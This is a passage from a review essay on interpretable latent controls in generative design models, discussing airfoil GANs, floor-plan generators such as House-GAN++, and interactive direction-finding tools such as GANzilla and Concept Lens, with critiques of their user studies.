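Later engineering work has kept the compact code but mostly has not tried to give each variable a nameable meaning. *Deep Generative Model for Efficient 3D Airfoil Parameterization and Generation* (Chen and Ramamurthy, 2021) moves from wing sections to whole wings. Its model, FFD-GAN, uses free-form deformation, which places a shape inside a lattice of control points and bends the shape by moving them. The generator turns a short code into movements of 64 control points around an average wing. FFD-GAN has no $Q$ network, so nothing in its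 training encourages each variable to control one attribute.

Of the wings that FFD-GAN generated at random, 94% were feasible, compared with less than 31% for ordinary free-form deformation and less than 14% for B-spline surfaces, another standard method. To count as feasible, a wing only had to avoid crossing itself and have a positive lift-to-drag ratio at one angle. In a search for the highest ratio, FFD-GAN passed 150 within the ten initial designs that the software tried before it began optimizing, while the other two methods needed at least 60 designs. The simulator ignored air viscosity, so the wings that scored best might not be the best in practice.

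In their conclusion, Chen and Ramamurthy say that they did not study whether the latent space was explainable or disentangled. Ideally, they write, each variable would capture one attribute, such as the wing's twist or dihedral (its upward tilt), which would help designers understand the model. Their training wings did have named parameters. A rule-based program built 47,344 wings from four to eight sections each, and every section had its own chord length, twist and position. But FFD-GAN learned only from points on the finished surfaces, without those parameters.

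Seng, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Battery Manifold Design with Heterogeneous Inputs Through Generative Adversarial Neural Networks*, tried to give the latent variables some meaning. A flow battery stores energy in liquids that it pumps through a cell, and the manifold is the set of channels that spreads the liquid across the cell. They drew 125 manifolds of five types in design software, mirrored and recombined the halves to get more, and trained an InfoGAN with eight latent variables on the pictures. They say that the latent variables of a conventional InfoGAN let a user control designs but have no interpretable meaning, although the training objective seems meant to give them one.

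Their remedy is to relate each variable to performance. After 35 simulations, they had statistical models that predict a manifold's charge capacity and average charge voltage, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. They took a large set of candidate codes and drew $N$ possible sets of results from these models. A candidate is Pareto optimal in a draw if no other candidate does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The probability that candidate $x_i$ is optimal is then roughly

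$$P(x_i) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} I_j(x_i)$$

where $I_j(x_i)$ is 1 if the candidate is Pareto optimal in draw $j$ and 0 otherwise. A design that is optimal in 80 of 100 draws has a probability of 0.8.

In plots of these probabilities against one variable at a time, good designs clustered near $-0.2$ on the first variable but ranged from $-0.6$ to 1.5 on the second. Seng and colleagues infer that the second variable controls a feature that helps different goals at different values. The designer learns where to set the first variable but not what it changes in the manifold. Seng and colleagues note that someone still has to work that out by hand.

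Seng and colleagues' most readable findings came from inspecting the best designs. Manifolds that admitted liquid at both edges and along the centre line seemed to store more charge than those with four or five channels, and making the outlet different from the inlet seemed to lower the voltage. In simulations, the search improved capacity by about 3% and voltage by about 7% over the initial designs. They have not yet confirmed the explanation for the lower voltage by experiment.

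### A diagram as the input

Architects can get readable inputs another way, by starting from a description they already use. Early in a project, an architect turns the client's wishes into a bubble diagram, with a bubble for each room and a line between rooms that connect. In *House-GAN++*, Nauata, Chu and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN to turn this diagram into a floor plan. The designer doesn't have to search for the input that means "kitchen next to dining room", because the training data included those labels.

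The software treats the diagram as a graph in which each node is a room with a type, such as bedroom or balcony, and each edge is an interior door or a front door. The generator gives every room and door its own noise vector and passes information between connected ones, so a kitchen's shape can depend on the dining room beside it. It then draws a mask for each room and door, which is a small picture of the area covered.

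House-GAN++ also refines its own plans. During training, Nauata and colleagues gave the generator the correct mask for each room or door half the time, so it learned both to draw whole plans and to complete partial ones. After training, they ran it ten times, feeding some of the masks from each run into the next. A designer could in principle use the same mechanism to keep the living room as it is and let the model rearrange everything else.

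Nauata and colleagues trained House-GAN++ on about 60,000 real floor plans and tested the results in three ways. To test realism, they had 10 architects and 10 amateurs (engineers and graduate students) choose the more realistic of two layouts or call a tie. A layout scored 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. House-GAN++ averaged 0.2, the earlier House-GAN 0.0, and two older systems $-0.7$ each. Nauata and colleagues consider House-GAN++ competitive even with architects' own plans. *House-GAN* (Nauata, 2020) shows some layouts from the earlier system that architects rated as good as the real plan and others that they rated worse.

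For designers, the most informative test is compatibility, which measures how closely a plan follows the diagram. Software turns each generated plan back into a graph and counts the changes needed to match the one requested. House-GAN++ needed 1.9 changes on average for five rooms and 3.9 for eight, compared with 2.5 and 5.3 for House-GAN. The eight-room test was deliberately hard, because training for it included only plans with five to seven rooms. Still, an architect who asked for eight rooms would find about four errors in the average plan, so the effects of the controls are not fully predictable even though their names are clear. The 20 judges rated how real the plans looked but did not try to design with the system, so their ratings don't show how predictable the controls are.

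### Later tests of floor plans

Güldilek, Ilal and Ekici, in *Combining Generative Adversarial Networks and Reinforcement Learning for Floor Plan Layout Generation*, a 2025 conference paper, added a control that the bubble diagram lacks, the size of each room. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to steer House-GAN++ towards the areas requested. In their example the results were:

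| Room | Requested (m²) | Generated (m²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50 | 49 | −2% |
| Bedroom | 70 | 70.44 | +1% |
| Bathroom | 30 | 30.62 | +2% |
| Living room | 100 | 182.87 | +83% |
| Balcony | 20 | 36.75 | +84% |

Three rooms are almost exact and two are nearly twice the size requested. Güldilek and colleagues attribute the deviations to the training data, in which balconies and small living rooms are rare. That explanation is plausible, but they also call the deviations small, and an error of 83 square metres is not small. In another version, users rated each plan from 1 to 10 and the ratings served as the reward, so users could steer towards qualities they hadn't put into words. This took many rounds, and Güldilek and colleagues expect users to tire of it. They do not report how many people took part.

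Rezve and Chowdhury (2025) tested their system with eight people in *Adjacency-Driven Interactive Planning Meets Pix2Pix*. Users fill in a table of which rooms should be connected or close together, the software draws it as a diagram, and a GAN translates the diagram into a plan. The participants, who included architecture students, professional architects and members of the public, each made one design without guidance and one with the system's suggestions. Layout quality, circulation and the match with the requested connections were all better in the guided designs. The sample was small, and if the guided attempt came second, practice could explain some of the gain. The system also scores plans on the same qualities that its suggestions are meant to improve.

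A plan can have the requested rooms and doors and still be badly organised. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax*, using an architectural theory, space syntax, that describes a building by how its spaces connect. A space has high integration if it is easy to reach from all the others. The measure works on convex spaces, so a room's shape matters as well as its doors, and an L-shaped living room counts as at least two spaces.

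In four collections of real homes from 15 countries, shared spaces such as living rooms had the highest integration, a measure of how easily a room can be reached from the others. Plans from HouseDiffusion, a diffusion model that generates room outlines, kept that order, but the median lead of the shared spaces was only 0.34, against 0.63 in real Chinese homes with the same number of rooms. In one generated plan with every room connected, the bathroom was easier to reach than the living room.

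Jiang and colleagues then trained five diffusion models further, with a reward for plans in which the living room leads. This brought the plans closer to real homes, reducing one measure of the gap by 27% and another by 32%. With a reward for the lead alone, the models could raise their scores by enlarging the plan, so the researchers added a penalty for extra area. The method improves the plans but gives the architect no new control, so someone who wants a secluded living room still cannot request one in the diagram.

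### What parameters chosen in advance leave out

Named parameters cover only what somebody thought to name. Wei and colleagues make this point about the airfoil families of the 1930s, whose parameters had a clear physical meaning but confined engineers to a narrow part of the design space. The bubble diagram in House-GAN++ has the same weakness, with ten types of node, including "unknown" and "outside", and two types of door. An architect can ask for a study off the hall, but not for morning light in the kitchen or a view from the stairs.

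In the flow-battery work, a learned code covered designs that no short set of named parameters could describe together. A manifold with two channels and one with a field of obstacles need different lists of dimensions, but the InfoGAN represented all five types in one space of eight variables. Some of its samples also had features that were in none of the training drawings, such as a wavy obstacle. The eight variables, however, had no names.

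A learned code is limited by its training data. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Bézier-GAN's airfoils covered about the same range of lift and drag as real ones. Hand-made parameters reached well beyond that range but also produced many useless shapes. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained on airfoils would not necessarily help with hydrofoils, which work in water. An engineer who needs an unusual shape may therefore do better with hand-made parameters, despite the wasted simulations.

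Wei and colleagues avoid part of this choice by not asking the code to be readable at all. Their diffusion model, DiffGeo, works with a code of 256 numbers, and the engineer states requirements about the finished shape. Each requirement becomes a formula $E$ that is zero when the shape meets it and grows as the shape departs from it. For a required cross-sectional area, it could be

$$E = (\text{area} - \text{target})^2$$

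The model turns random noise into a code in 1,000 steps, and at each step the software shifts the code in the direction that lowers $E$. If the result still misses the target, the software adds some noise back and repeats the later steps. An engineer can set a new requirement, such as how the twist should vary along a turbine blade, without retraining the model. DiffGeo produced varied airfoils after training on only 50 examples, while a GAN that Wei and colleagues trained for comparison produced shapes that were nearly identical to one another when it had fewer than 250.

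So far, Wei and colleagues have used only geometric requirements, leaving performance targets for later. The approach suits any quality with a formula whose slope the software can calculate. Podehl's measure of tension in a curve would probably qualify, with some smoothing. Nobody has such a formula for how rugged a jacket looks, and a designer may recognise the right jacket only on seeing it.

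## The view that designers should find their own directions by looking

Software can generate a hundred jackets and let the designer choose the one that looks rugged. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built several tools on this idea. The designer looks at pictures of what different directions do, tries some on a design and keeps the useful ones, without needing to name them.

Supporters of this view argue that controls chosen in advance suit nobody exactly, since two designers who ask for a softer shoulder may want different changes. In *GANzilla*, Evirgen and Chen (2022) argue that methods such as GANSpace lead to "one-size-fits-all" directions and give users no way to specify their own. Supporters also argue that people can understand a control from its effects. If a row of five dresses shows the sleeves getting fuller, a designer can use the slider without knowing the term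 "bishop sleeve".

Evirgen and Chen also object that StyleCLIP accepts only a limited set of phrases. A user can type anything, but the objection holds for trade terms that CLIP never learned.

### GANzilla: sorting random changes by eye

Evirgen and Chen built their tool, GANzilla, on a StyleGAN2 model of faces, and it edits the model's style parameters. Suppose that the user wants to make a face happier:

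1. **Brush.** The user paints over the mouth in a few example images. The software works out which style parameters matter most in the painted areas and keeps those. The user can skip this step, in which case edits may affect the whole face.
2. **Sample.** The software makes a large number of random directions. For each one, it picks a small subset of the parameters it kept and raises or lowers each by a random amount.
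3. **Cluster.** It applies every direction to an example image, encodes the results with CLIP, and sorts them into groups of similar pictures. There are six groups by default, and the screen shows one picture from each.
4. **Gather and scatter.** The user selects the promising groups, which is called gathering, and can look at all the directions in them. Scattering then produces new directions from the selected ones and sorts these into new groups. The user can repeat this or go back and try another branch.
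5. **Test.** The user applies a direction to other faces, with a separate strength slider for each, and saves it if it works.

The software has to compare pictures because the numbers in two directions are not comparable. A change of the same size may transform the face when made to one style parameter and be invisible when made to another.

To scatter, the software repeatedly picks two of the gathered directions at random, averages them, and adds a random vector $\varepsilon$ for variety:

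$$d_{new} = \frac{d_a + d_b}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the first of two style parameters opens the mouth and the second widens the eyes. If the user gathers $d_a = (2, 0)$ and $d_b = (0, 2)$, their average is $(1, 1)$, which makes both changes at half strength. Doubling the slider setting restores both to full strength. Several participants in Evirgen and Chen's study used scattering this way to combine features they had found in separate groups.

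The designer doesn't have to use words, but the tool still depends on CLIP to sort the pictures. If CLIP gave two jackets with different lapels almost the same encoding, the tool would probably put them in the same group, and the designer would see only one of them until they opened the group.

### What the GANzilla study measured

Evirgen and Chen tested GANzilla with 12 people from a university. Eleven had studied engineering or engineering management, one had studied medicine, and none was a designer. Each person did three matching tasks and three open-ended ones.

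In the matching tasks, participants saw several faces before and after an edit and looked for a direction that reproduced it. Evirgen and Chen scored the results by the cosine similarity between a face-recognition network's encodings of the participant's image and the target image.

| Matching task | Unedited face | Participants' edits (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.422 |
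| 3 | 0.377 | 0.544 |

They also edited the same faces along 1,000 random directions. In 33 of the 36 attempts, the participant's image ranked among the five closest to the target. So in about seven minutes per task, people found directions that random sampling would rarely produce. But the scores remained well below a perfect 1, and the average gain in the first task (0.06) was smaller than the spread between participants (0.12). One participant said finding the main change, a bigger smile, was easy but matching the secondary changes was hard.

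In the open-ended tasks, participants had to make faces look old, happy or surprised. Software that estimates age and emotion rated the faces as 10 years older on average, and its confidence that they were happy or surprised rose by 45% and 57%. On average, participants rated their own success between 5.8 and 6.1 out of 7. Participants with the same goal also produced visibly different faces, which supports the argument that no ready-made direction would have suited them all.

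Participants made little use of the gathering and scattering that the tool was built around. They scattered 1.6 times per matching task and 1.2 times per open-ended task, and four people did about half of all the scattering. They spent much more of their time testing directions on other faces, 45% in the matching tasks and 59% in the open-ended ones. They rated this the most useful feature, at 6.7 out of 7. Many also ran the slider backwards to check that they understood a direction. One participant who couldn't find the right direction found its opposite and used a negative strength. This is good evidence that people can learn a control from its effects. However, a tool with named directions could offer the same test on several images, so the result isn't evidence against naming directions.

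The study leaves most questions about designers open. Nearly everyone reads faces expertly, but noticing that an armhole has moved takes more training. Designers have that training, so they might do better with garments than these participants would, but nobody has checked this with GANzilla. Evirgen and Chen suggest product designers as a group for future studies. They did not compare the tool with GANSpace or other automatic methods, which they regard as complementary. The open-ended tasks stated the goal in a word, so only the matching tasks tested whether people can steer towards something they have seen but not named.

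### GANravel: cleaning up a direction

GANzilla's directions were still entangled. One participant found that making a face happy also changed its skin tone, and others noticed changes outside the area they had brushed. Scattering sometimes helped by putting the wanted and unwanted changes into different groups.

Evirgen and Chen made this repair the main purpose of their next tool, *GANravel* (2023). The user starts with a direction that is roughly right and improves it by choosing example images, weighting them, and masking parts of the picture. A designer could try to remove an unwanted print this way without having a direction for prints, which InterFaceGAN's subtraction would need.

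Evirgen and Chen tested GANravel in two studies with 16 students each. In the first, they measured how well edits preserved the person's identity and unrelated attributes. GANravel's directions were less entangled than those of InterFaceGAN, GANSpace, GANzilla and StyleFlow, a method that learns from labelled faces. In the second, students used GANravel to make dog memes, which is closer to creative work than matching a target but still far from designing a product. Some users were confused when a direction that worked on some images failed on others.

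### LatentGandr: different controls in each neighbourhood

GANSpace runs PCA once on the whole latent space, so a lion and a fox get the same sliders. Some of those sliders mainly turn one kind of animal into another, which doesn't help a designer adjust a lion's mane. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space into neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each.

This can reduce the number of controls. Suppose all the good designs lie on a circle of radius 1 in a two-dimensional latent space. PCA on the whole circle needs two directions, but near the point $(1, 0)$ a short piece of the circle is almost a vertical line. A piece that extends 0.2 radians either way reaches 0.199 up and down and bends inwards by only 0.020, so one vertical slider is nearly enough there.

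The software uses the same geometry to set the size of a neighbourhood. If the piece extends 0.4 radians instead, its height roughly doubles to 0.389, but its bend roughly quadruples to 0.079. In general, the spread along real directions of variation grows in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood, the spread from curvature grows with the square of the size, and the spread from noise stays about the same. The software measures the spread of the codes at many sizes, finds a range of sizes where both noise and curvature are small, and covers the space with neighbourhoods in that range.

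The user first picks a neighbourhood from a map that shows the average image of each neighbourhood as a thumbnail. The software then displays grids of images. In each grid, the images vary along one local PCA direction from left to right and another from top to bottom, so the user can choose a picture instead of setting two sliders.

In a model of wild animals, six local directions reproduced the codes more accurately than eight directions from the whole space. In a user study, fifteen students, including some from art and graphic design, tried to recreate six target images with LatentGandr and the same six with GANSlider, a tool that gives each whole-space PCA direction a slider with preview images. Accuracy was about the same, but LatentGandr took more interactions and more time. Li and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms GANSlider, which is true of the geometric tests but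 not of the students' results. They also show a case in which LatentGandr's image looked closer to the target despite a worse score, but this is only one example.

The students found LatentGandr better for choosing a starting point and sliders better for fine adjustment, which suggests using both tools. Several also wanted labels such as "ears" or "eyes" on the controls, even though they could see the pictures. This counts against the view that looking is enough.

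### PolyGandr: a direction from two examples

PolyGandr, by an overlapping team, lets the user define a direction by pointing at examples. Its main screen is a map of sampled designs with similar ones close together. The user places three circles on it, one for the design to edit, $z_0$, and two for a contrasting pair, $z_{pos}$ and $z_{neg}$. A slider sets the step size $\alpha$:

$$z_{new} = z_0 + \alpha\,(z_{pos} - z_{neg})$$

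Each circle represents a weighted average of the designs it covers, with designs nearer its centre counting for more. In one version, a design's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. If a circle covers two designs, 1 and 3 units from its centre, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

The pair of examples a designer chooses determines what else changes along with the intended feature. Suppose the first number in a dress's code is sleeve length and the second is the strength of the floral print. If the positive example is a long-sleeved floral dress, $(2, 1)$, and the negative one is a short-sleeved plain dress, $(0, 0)$, the direction is $(2, 1)$, so lengthening the sleeves also strengthens the print. If the designer swaps the negative example for a short-sleeved floral dress, $(0, 1)$, the direction becomes $(2, 0)$ and the print stays the same.

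Li and colleagues demonstrate this kind of repair on faces. They made an ageing direction by putting one circle over older faces and another over younger ones. Moving a woman's face far along this direction turned it into a man's. They then opened a second view, where the user can change the weights of neighbouring examples by dragging them closer or further away. They adjusted the mixture of younger faces until the woman aged without changing gender. The user only has to notice the problem and try other examples.

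They also used Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model, to make a map of 4,000 chairs in six styles, including the Panton and Wassily chairs. The map responded fairly quickly when a user moved a single point, but it took several seconds to show a whole series of steps. This delay matters more here than in a tool with named sliders, because the designer has to look at many results to learn what a direction does.

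The only evidence from a user is a 40-minute session with an engineer who had spent five years on rotational kirigami. These structures start as a flat, cut sheet and rise into a three-dimensional frame as parts of the sheet rotate. This version had no GAN. The map showed 20,000 four-sided shapes for the rotating parts, and a geometric solver turned the chosen shape into a cutting pattern.

The engineer used the map to jump between very different shapes, which would otherwise have taken many separate edits. But once a shape looked promising, the engineer preferred to move its corners directly instead of mixing it with its neighbours. This fits the case for readable parameters, at least for the later stages of design. When a shape could not be built, the software reported the failure but gave little help with fixing it, so the engineer worked largely by trial and error. The engineer wanted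 the map to show where the nearest workable designs were.

### Form Forge: 512 controls for building forms

*Form Forge* (Dunnell and Lippman, 2024) shows the user every latent number at once. Dunnell and Lippman adapted a StyleGAN2 model to 1,017 sketches from François Blanciak's book *SITELESS: 1001 Building Forms*, so that architects could explore similar forms that Blanciak never drew. The generated form appears in the middle of the screen, inside a ring of 512 tick marks, one for each number in the latent code. Moving the cursor outside the ring lengthens the tick at that angle and raises its number, and moving it inside shortens the tick and lowers the number. The user can save a form with all its settings and return to it later.

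Dunnell and Lippman did not run a user study, but in preliminary tests they found that the connection between a tick and the form was not intuitive, and that users might struggle to predict what a change would do. This is to be expected, because the ticks control the raw axes of $z$. Each tick also takes up only 0.7 degrees of the ring, so it is hard to change one without touching its neighbours. Form Forge could still be a good source of surprises, but an architect who wanted a taller tower would not know which tick to move. GANzilla's software, by contrast, selects and sorts directions before the user starts looking.

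### Choosing between pictures, with no controls at all

Some tools hide the directions completely. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) show the user four car wheels and ask which is closest to the goal. A statistical model uses each answer to propose the next four.

Their wheels come from a program with nine parameters, such as the positions of the points that bend a spoke. Of the 2,450,000 parameter combinations they checked, only 30,502 (about 1.2%) passed tests of geometry and of a simplified load. They trained a variational autoencoder on the wheels that passed and got a five-dimensional latent space. Then 40 people searched for ten target wheels in both the original parameter space and the latent space, making 20 choices per target.

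People got closer to the target shapes in the five-dimensional space, and more of the wheels they saw were feasible. They also made each choice slightly faster, in 5.5 seconds rather than 5.8. The screening was essential, because searching by eye is efficient only if most of the pictures are worth looking at. In simulations with an automatic chooser, a latent space trained on unscreened wheels did worse than the original nine parameters.

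The task gave everyone a target to copy, so the study can't show how the method works for a designer whose goal changes. Owaki and colleagues also warn that screening may remove valuable unconventional designs. They cite an earlier study in which similar guided search helped novice designers reach better solutions but made them feel less in control. A designer who only picks preferred designs also never learns what the model can vary, so this approach does little to make the model legible.

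### What current interfaces expose

These tools are unusual. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) surveys 51 research systems and practitioners' tools, mainly from 2021 to 2025. It describes each by what the user handles (such as a text box, slider or brush), what this changes inside the model, and the rule that connects the two. Most rely on text prompts and on images that guide the result, such as a reference picture or a mask. Inside the model, they most often change feature maps, which are the grids of numbers between layers, or LoRA weights, which are small add-on adjustments to a trained model. The rule is usually fixed, with one control for one operation.

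The survey left out tools for open-ended browsing that don't let the user steer, so it probably understates how much designers can already do by looking. But it shows that people still usually steer image models by describing the result they want, in words or with another picture.

The survey also criticises how sliders work. In GANSlider, each step moves the latent code by the same distance, and in SliderSpace, a similar tool for diffusion models, each step changes the model's weights by the same amount. Equal changes inside a model often produce very unequal changes in the picture, so the survey proposes that equal slider steps should produce roughly equal visible changes.

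This matters most for people who learn what a control does by looking. If the first half of a sleeve slider has no visible effect, a designer may decide that the slider does nothing and move on.

### Making equal steps look equal

Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, identify three faults in current sliders. A dead zone is a stretch in which the picture barely changes. A jump is a short stretch in which it changes a lot. A reversal is a stretch in which moving forward partly undoes the edit. Their goal for an even slider is

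$$D(x_{src}, x_s) = s \, D(x_{src}, x_{edit})$$

Here $x_{src}$ is the original image, $x_{edit}$ is the fully edited one, and $x_s$ is the image at slider position $s$, between 0 and 1. $D$ measures how different two images look. At $s = 0.5$, the image should have changed half as much as it will at $s = 1$.

One remedy is to relabel the slider. Suppose that a sleeve edit has produced 10% of its visible change at half strength and 80% at three-quarters strength. Halfway along the slider, the designer should get 50% of the change. If the change is steady between those two strengths, the software should use a strength of

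$$0.5 + 0.25 \times \frac{0.5 - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1} \approx 0.64$$

Relabelling can't repair a reversal, because a reversal makes some amounts of change occur at more than one strength. When Serrano-Lozano and colleagues relabelled SliderEdit, an earlier slider, its steps became more even but its reversals got worse by 34%. So they first trained an add-on to an image editor to make the change steady, then relabelled the slider.

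They asked 25 people to compare pairs of sliders from seven methods, 881 pairs in all. Their slider won about 82% of the time, both for overall quality and for how evenly it spread the change. The runners-up won about 61%. This is good evidence that people notice uneven sliders and dislike them, although the participants judged finished sliders and did not use them to design anything.

*FreeSliders* (2025) respaced the settings of diffusion sliders so that equal steps would give visually equal changes, although Serrano-Lozano and colleagues, writing later, say they know of no earlier work that made visual evenness a goal for image-editing sliders. Both methods work on diffusion-type models, but the relabelling step needs only a series of images and a way to compare them. It should therefore work just as well for a GAN direction, provided there are no reversals.

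The steps are even according to a software measure that matches human judgement only approximately. In a separate test, 15 people judged which of two edits had changed an image more, and the measure had a correlation of 0.86 with their answers. It also counts every visible change, so if a direction that lengthens sleeves also adds a floral print, the print may account for most of the measured difference, and the sleeves could still lengthen in jumps.

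*Measured Sliders* (2026) addresses this by measuring particular properties, such as brightness and colour temperature. It calibrates each slider to the change in its own property and trains it to leave the others unchanged. Pattern cutters would probably prefer this to visual evenness, because they think of a hem in centimetres. However, somebody first has to decide which properties to measure, so the designer is back to choosing from a list made in advance.

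## Does a named direction mean the same thing for every design?

A "sleeve length" slider that changes one dress in even steps may do something different to another. If designers have to relearn what the slider does for each starting design, its label is not very useful.

Most of the methods described so far add the same vector to every code, assuming that a direction has the same effect everywhere. Researchers call such directions global. Some researchers doubt that a latent space has one direction for each attribute, so they calculate a separate, local direction for each code or neighbourhood. Schwettmann and colleagues' results give this doubt some support, since their crowdworkers' recognition score fell from 0.66 to 0.39 when a word's direction was applied to a new type of scene.

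### One direction from many starting points

Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022), in *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, built a tool that checks a direction by applying it to many faces. For each code $w$, the software first removes whatever the code already has along the direction $n$, so that all the faces start level:

$$\tilde{w} = w - (n \cdot w)\, n$$

It then moves in equal steps to either side of $\tilde{w}$ and makes an image at each step. Classifiers score every image for attributes such as smiling or youth, and the software fits a straight line to each attribute's scores. The slope measures how fast the attribute changes, and $R^2$ measures how closely the scores follow the line. If a "smile" direction is consistent, the smile scores rise steeply and stay close to the line for nearly all the faces.

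Jeong and colleagues found many cases in a StyleGAN face model where the same direction affected faces differently. When they applied one direction for youth to three faces, the first became younger and changed little else, the second also changed its smile, and the third lost its glasses.

They also compared two directions for smiling, one from InterFaceGAN and one from SeFa. InterFaceGAN's direction produced smiles and raised cheekbones much more consistently, while SeFa's worked clearly only for some faces, including a group of children. But InterFaceGAN's direction also added glasses to a few people, which SeFa's never did. A direction can therefore be better on average and still be worse for a particular face.

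Some side effects were also more widespread than others. The youth direction turned faces female across much of the latent space. A direction for pale skin also reduced smiling, but mainly in one cluster of codes, which seemed to belong to young people. InterFaceGAN's subtraction suits widespread side effects. Subtracting a smile component from the pale-skin direction would alter the edit for every face to correct it for one cluster.

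The tool's main limitation is that it depends on the attribute classifiers. To check a direction for armholes, a designer would need a classifier that can score armholes.

### Concept Lens

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Lens*, dropped the attribute classifiers and examined hundreds of directions at once. They started from an observation in earlier work, that a direction may make the same change throughout one part of the latent space and elsewhere make a different change or none. Their tool helps a user find out where each direction works:

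1. Draw 400 random codes from a StyleGAN2 model, and calculate 400 directions with a modified version of SeFa. The directions come from the early layers, which control overall form.
2. Apply every direction to every code with $\alpha = 5$, which gives 160,000 edited images, and encode the images with a version of CLIP.
3. Group the codes whose images look alike, and group the directions whose edits look alike. Each grouping is a tree, with broad groups that split into narrower ones.
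4. Show the two trees along the edges of the screen and the edited images between them. The user picks a branch of each tree to see what those directions do to those designs.

The distance between two directions $d_j$ and $d_k$ is the average difference between their results over all $N$ codes, where $f$ is the encoding of the generated image:

$$D(d_j, d_k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \| f(w_i + \alpha d_j) - f(w_i + \alpha d_k) \|$$

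Concept Lens uses colour to show how large and consistent the edits are. For each edit, it measures how far the image's encoding moved, then calculates the mean and standard deviation over a group. Suppose a sleeve direction moves three fitted dresses by 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, and three wrap dresses by 0.02, 0.30 and 0.58. Both means are 0.30, but the standard deviation is about 0.01 for the fitted dresses and 0.23 for the wrap dresses. Concept Lens would colour the fitted group blue, for large and consistent edits, and the wrap group purple, for large and variable ones.

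In a model of cat faces, one direction closed the eyes of most cats but not of a group of kittens. Jeong and colleagues found that kittens in the dataset usually have their eyes open. In another group, which included orange and white Maine Coons, the same direction closed the eyes and opened the mouth. A designer who had tried the direction on only a few adult cats of other breeds would have named it "closed eyes", which would have been wrong for both groups.

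In a model of various animals, one group of directions consistently added leopard spots. Another mixed fox-like features with colour changes, and the resulting animals varied in species.

Human faces gave the most encouraging case. Jeong and colleagues picked out a group of women with glasses and found several small sets of directions, scattered across the tree, that removed the glasses. When they regrouped the directions by their effects on these women alone, a set stood out that removed the glasses and left the faces largely unchanged. Averaging over all 400 codes had hidden this control.

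The colours record only how much an image changes, not what changes. If a direction lengthened the sleeves of one dress and added a print to another, and both edits moved the encoding by 0.30, the group would appear consistent. The user can catch this by looking at the pictures, but there are 160,000 of them. Jeong and colleagues also present selected cases, without counting how many of the 400 directions work for every design, and they had not yet tested the tool with users.

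### What pictures alone cannot settle

If a training method gave every attribute its own variable, the attribute's name would hold for all designs. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such variables from unlabelled pictures unless it makes assumptions about the data and the model.

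The theorem assumes that a few independent factors, such as sleeve length and hem length, determine every picture. It then constructs a second set of factors that produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, but each factor in the second set depends on every factor in the first. A method that gets only the pictures cannot tell which set is the real one. If its variables match one set neatly, they mix together the factors of the other. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues note that the result holds even with unlimited data.

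The proof generalises the earlier example of two airfoil generators, which relied on normal distributions. A cloud of independent, normally distributed points is round, so it looks the same after a rotation. Other distributions are not round, so the proof first converts each factor to a normal scale with a function $T$, then applies a rotation $A$ with no zero entries, and converts back:

$$f(u) = T^{-1}(A\, T(u))$$

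Suppose sleeve length and hem length each run evenly from 0 to 1. A dress with long sleeves and an average hem is at $(0.9, 0.5)$. On the normal scale these values become 1.28 and 0. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into

$$\frac{1.28 - 0}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.91, \qquad \frac{1.28 + 0}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.91$$

and converting back gives $(0.82, 0.82)$. A dress with average sleeves and an average hem stays at $(0.5, 0.5)$. So when only the sleeves get longer, both of the new numbers rise. Yet over the whole collection the new numbers are still independent and still run evenly from 0 to 1, so a generator built on them would make exactly the same dresses equally often.

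Useful directions are still possible. The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. StyleGAN has some built-in structure of this kind, since its early layers can control only large features. The theorem also applies only to methods that don't use labels. A classifier, a crowdworker, CLIP or a designer who names a slider after trying it all add information that the pictures lack. A designer also needs only a direction that lengthens sleeves and a way to check it, not the true factors.

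The same work includes a large experiment with a more practical warning. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods meant to separate factors, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the factors were separated. The method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training. Without labels, the researchers could not tell good runs from bad ones. Settings that had worked on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset 59% of the time.

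These models were variational autoencoders, so the percentages may not apply to GANs, although Grey and colleagues gave a similar warning about them.

### How far the training data lets a direction go

A direction can also fail because the generator has too few examples of what the designer wants. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola measured this with edits that ordinary software can make, such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. They looked for the direction that best reproduces the edit:

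$$d^* = \arg\min_d \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha} \, \| G(z + \alpha d) - \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha) \|^2$$

They used a BigGAN trained on 1,000 categories of photographs and learned one direction per edit for all the categories, which makes this a good test of whether a control carries over from one category to another. The controls carried over only partly. A direction that turned red sports cars blue could not recolour fire engines. A redness direction worked on a jellyfish, but a goldfinch stayed yellow. When they tried to zoom in on a Persian cat, the cat grew at first and then stopped growing, however much further they moved the latent code.

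The researchers suspected that the limit depended on how much each category's photographs varied, because nearly all fire engines are red but sports cars come in many colours. For 100 categories per edit, they compared how much an attribute varied in the training photographs with how far the direction could move it. The zoom direction had a wide range on laptops, which appear at many sizes in the photographs, and a narrow range on robins, which vary little in size.

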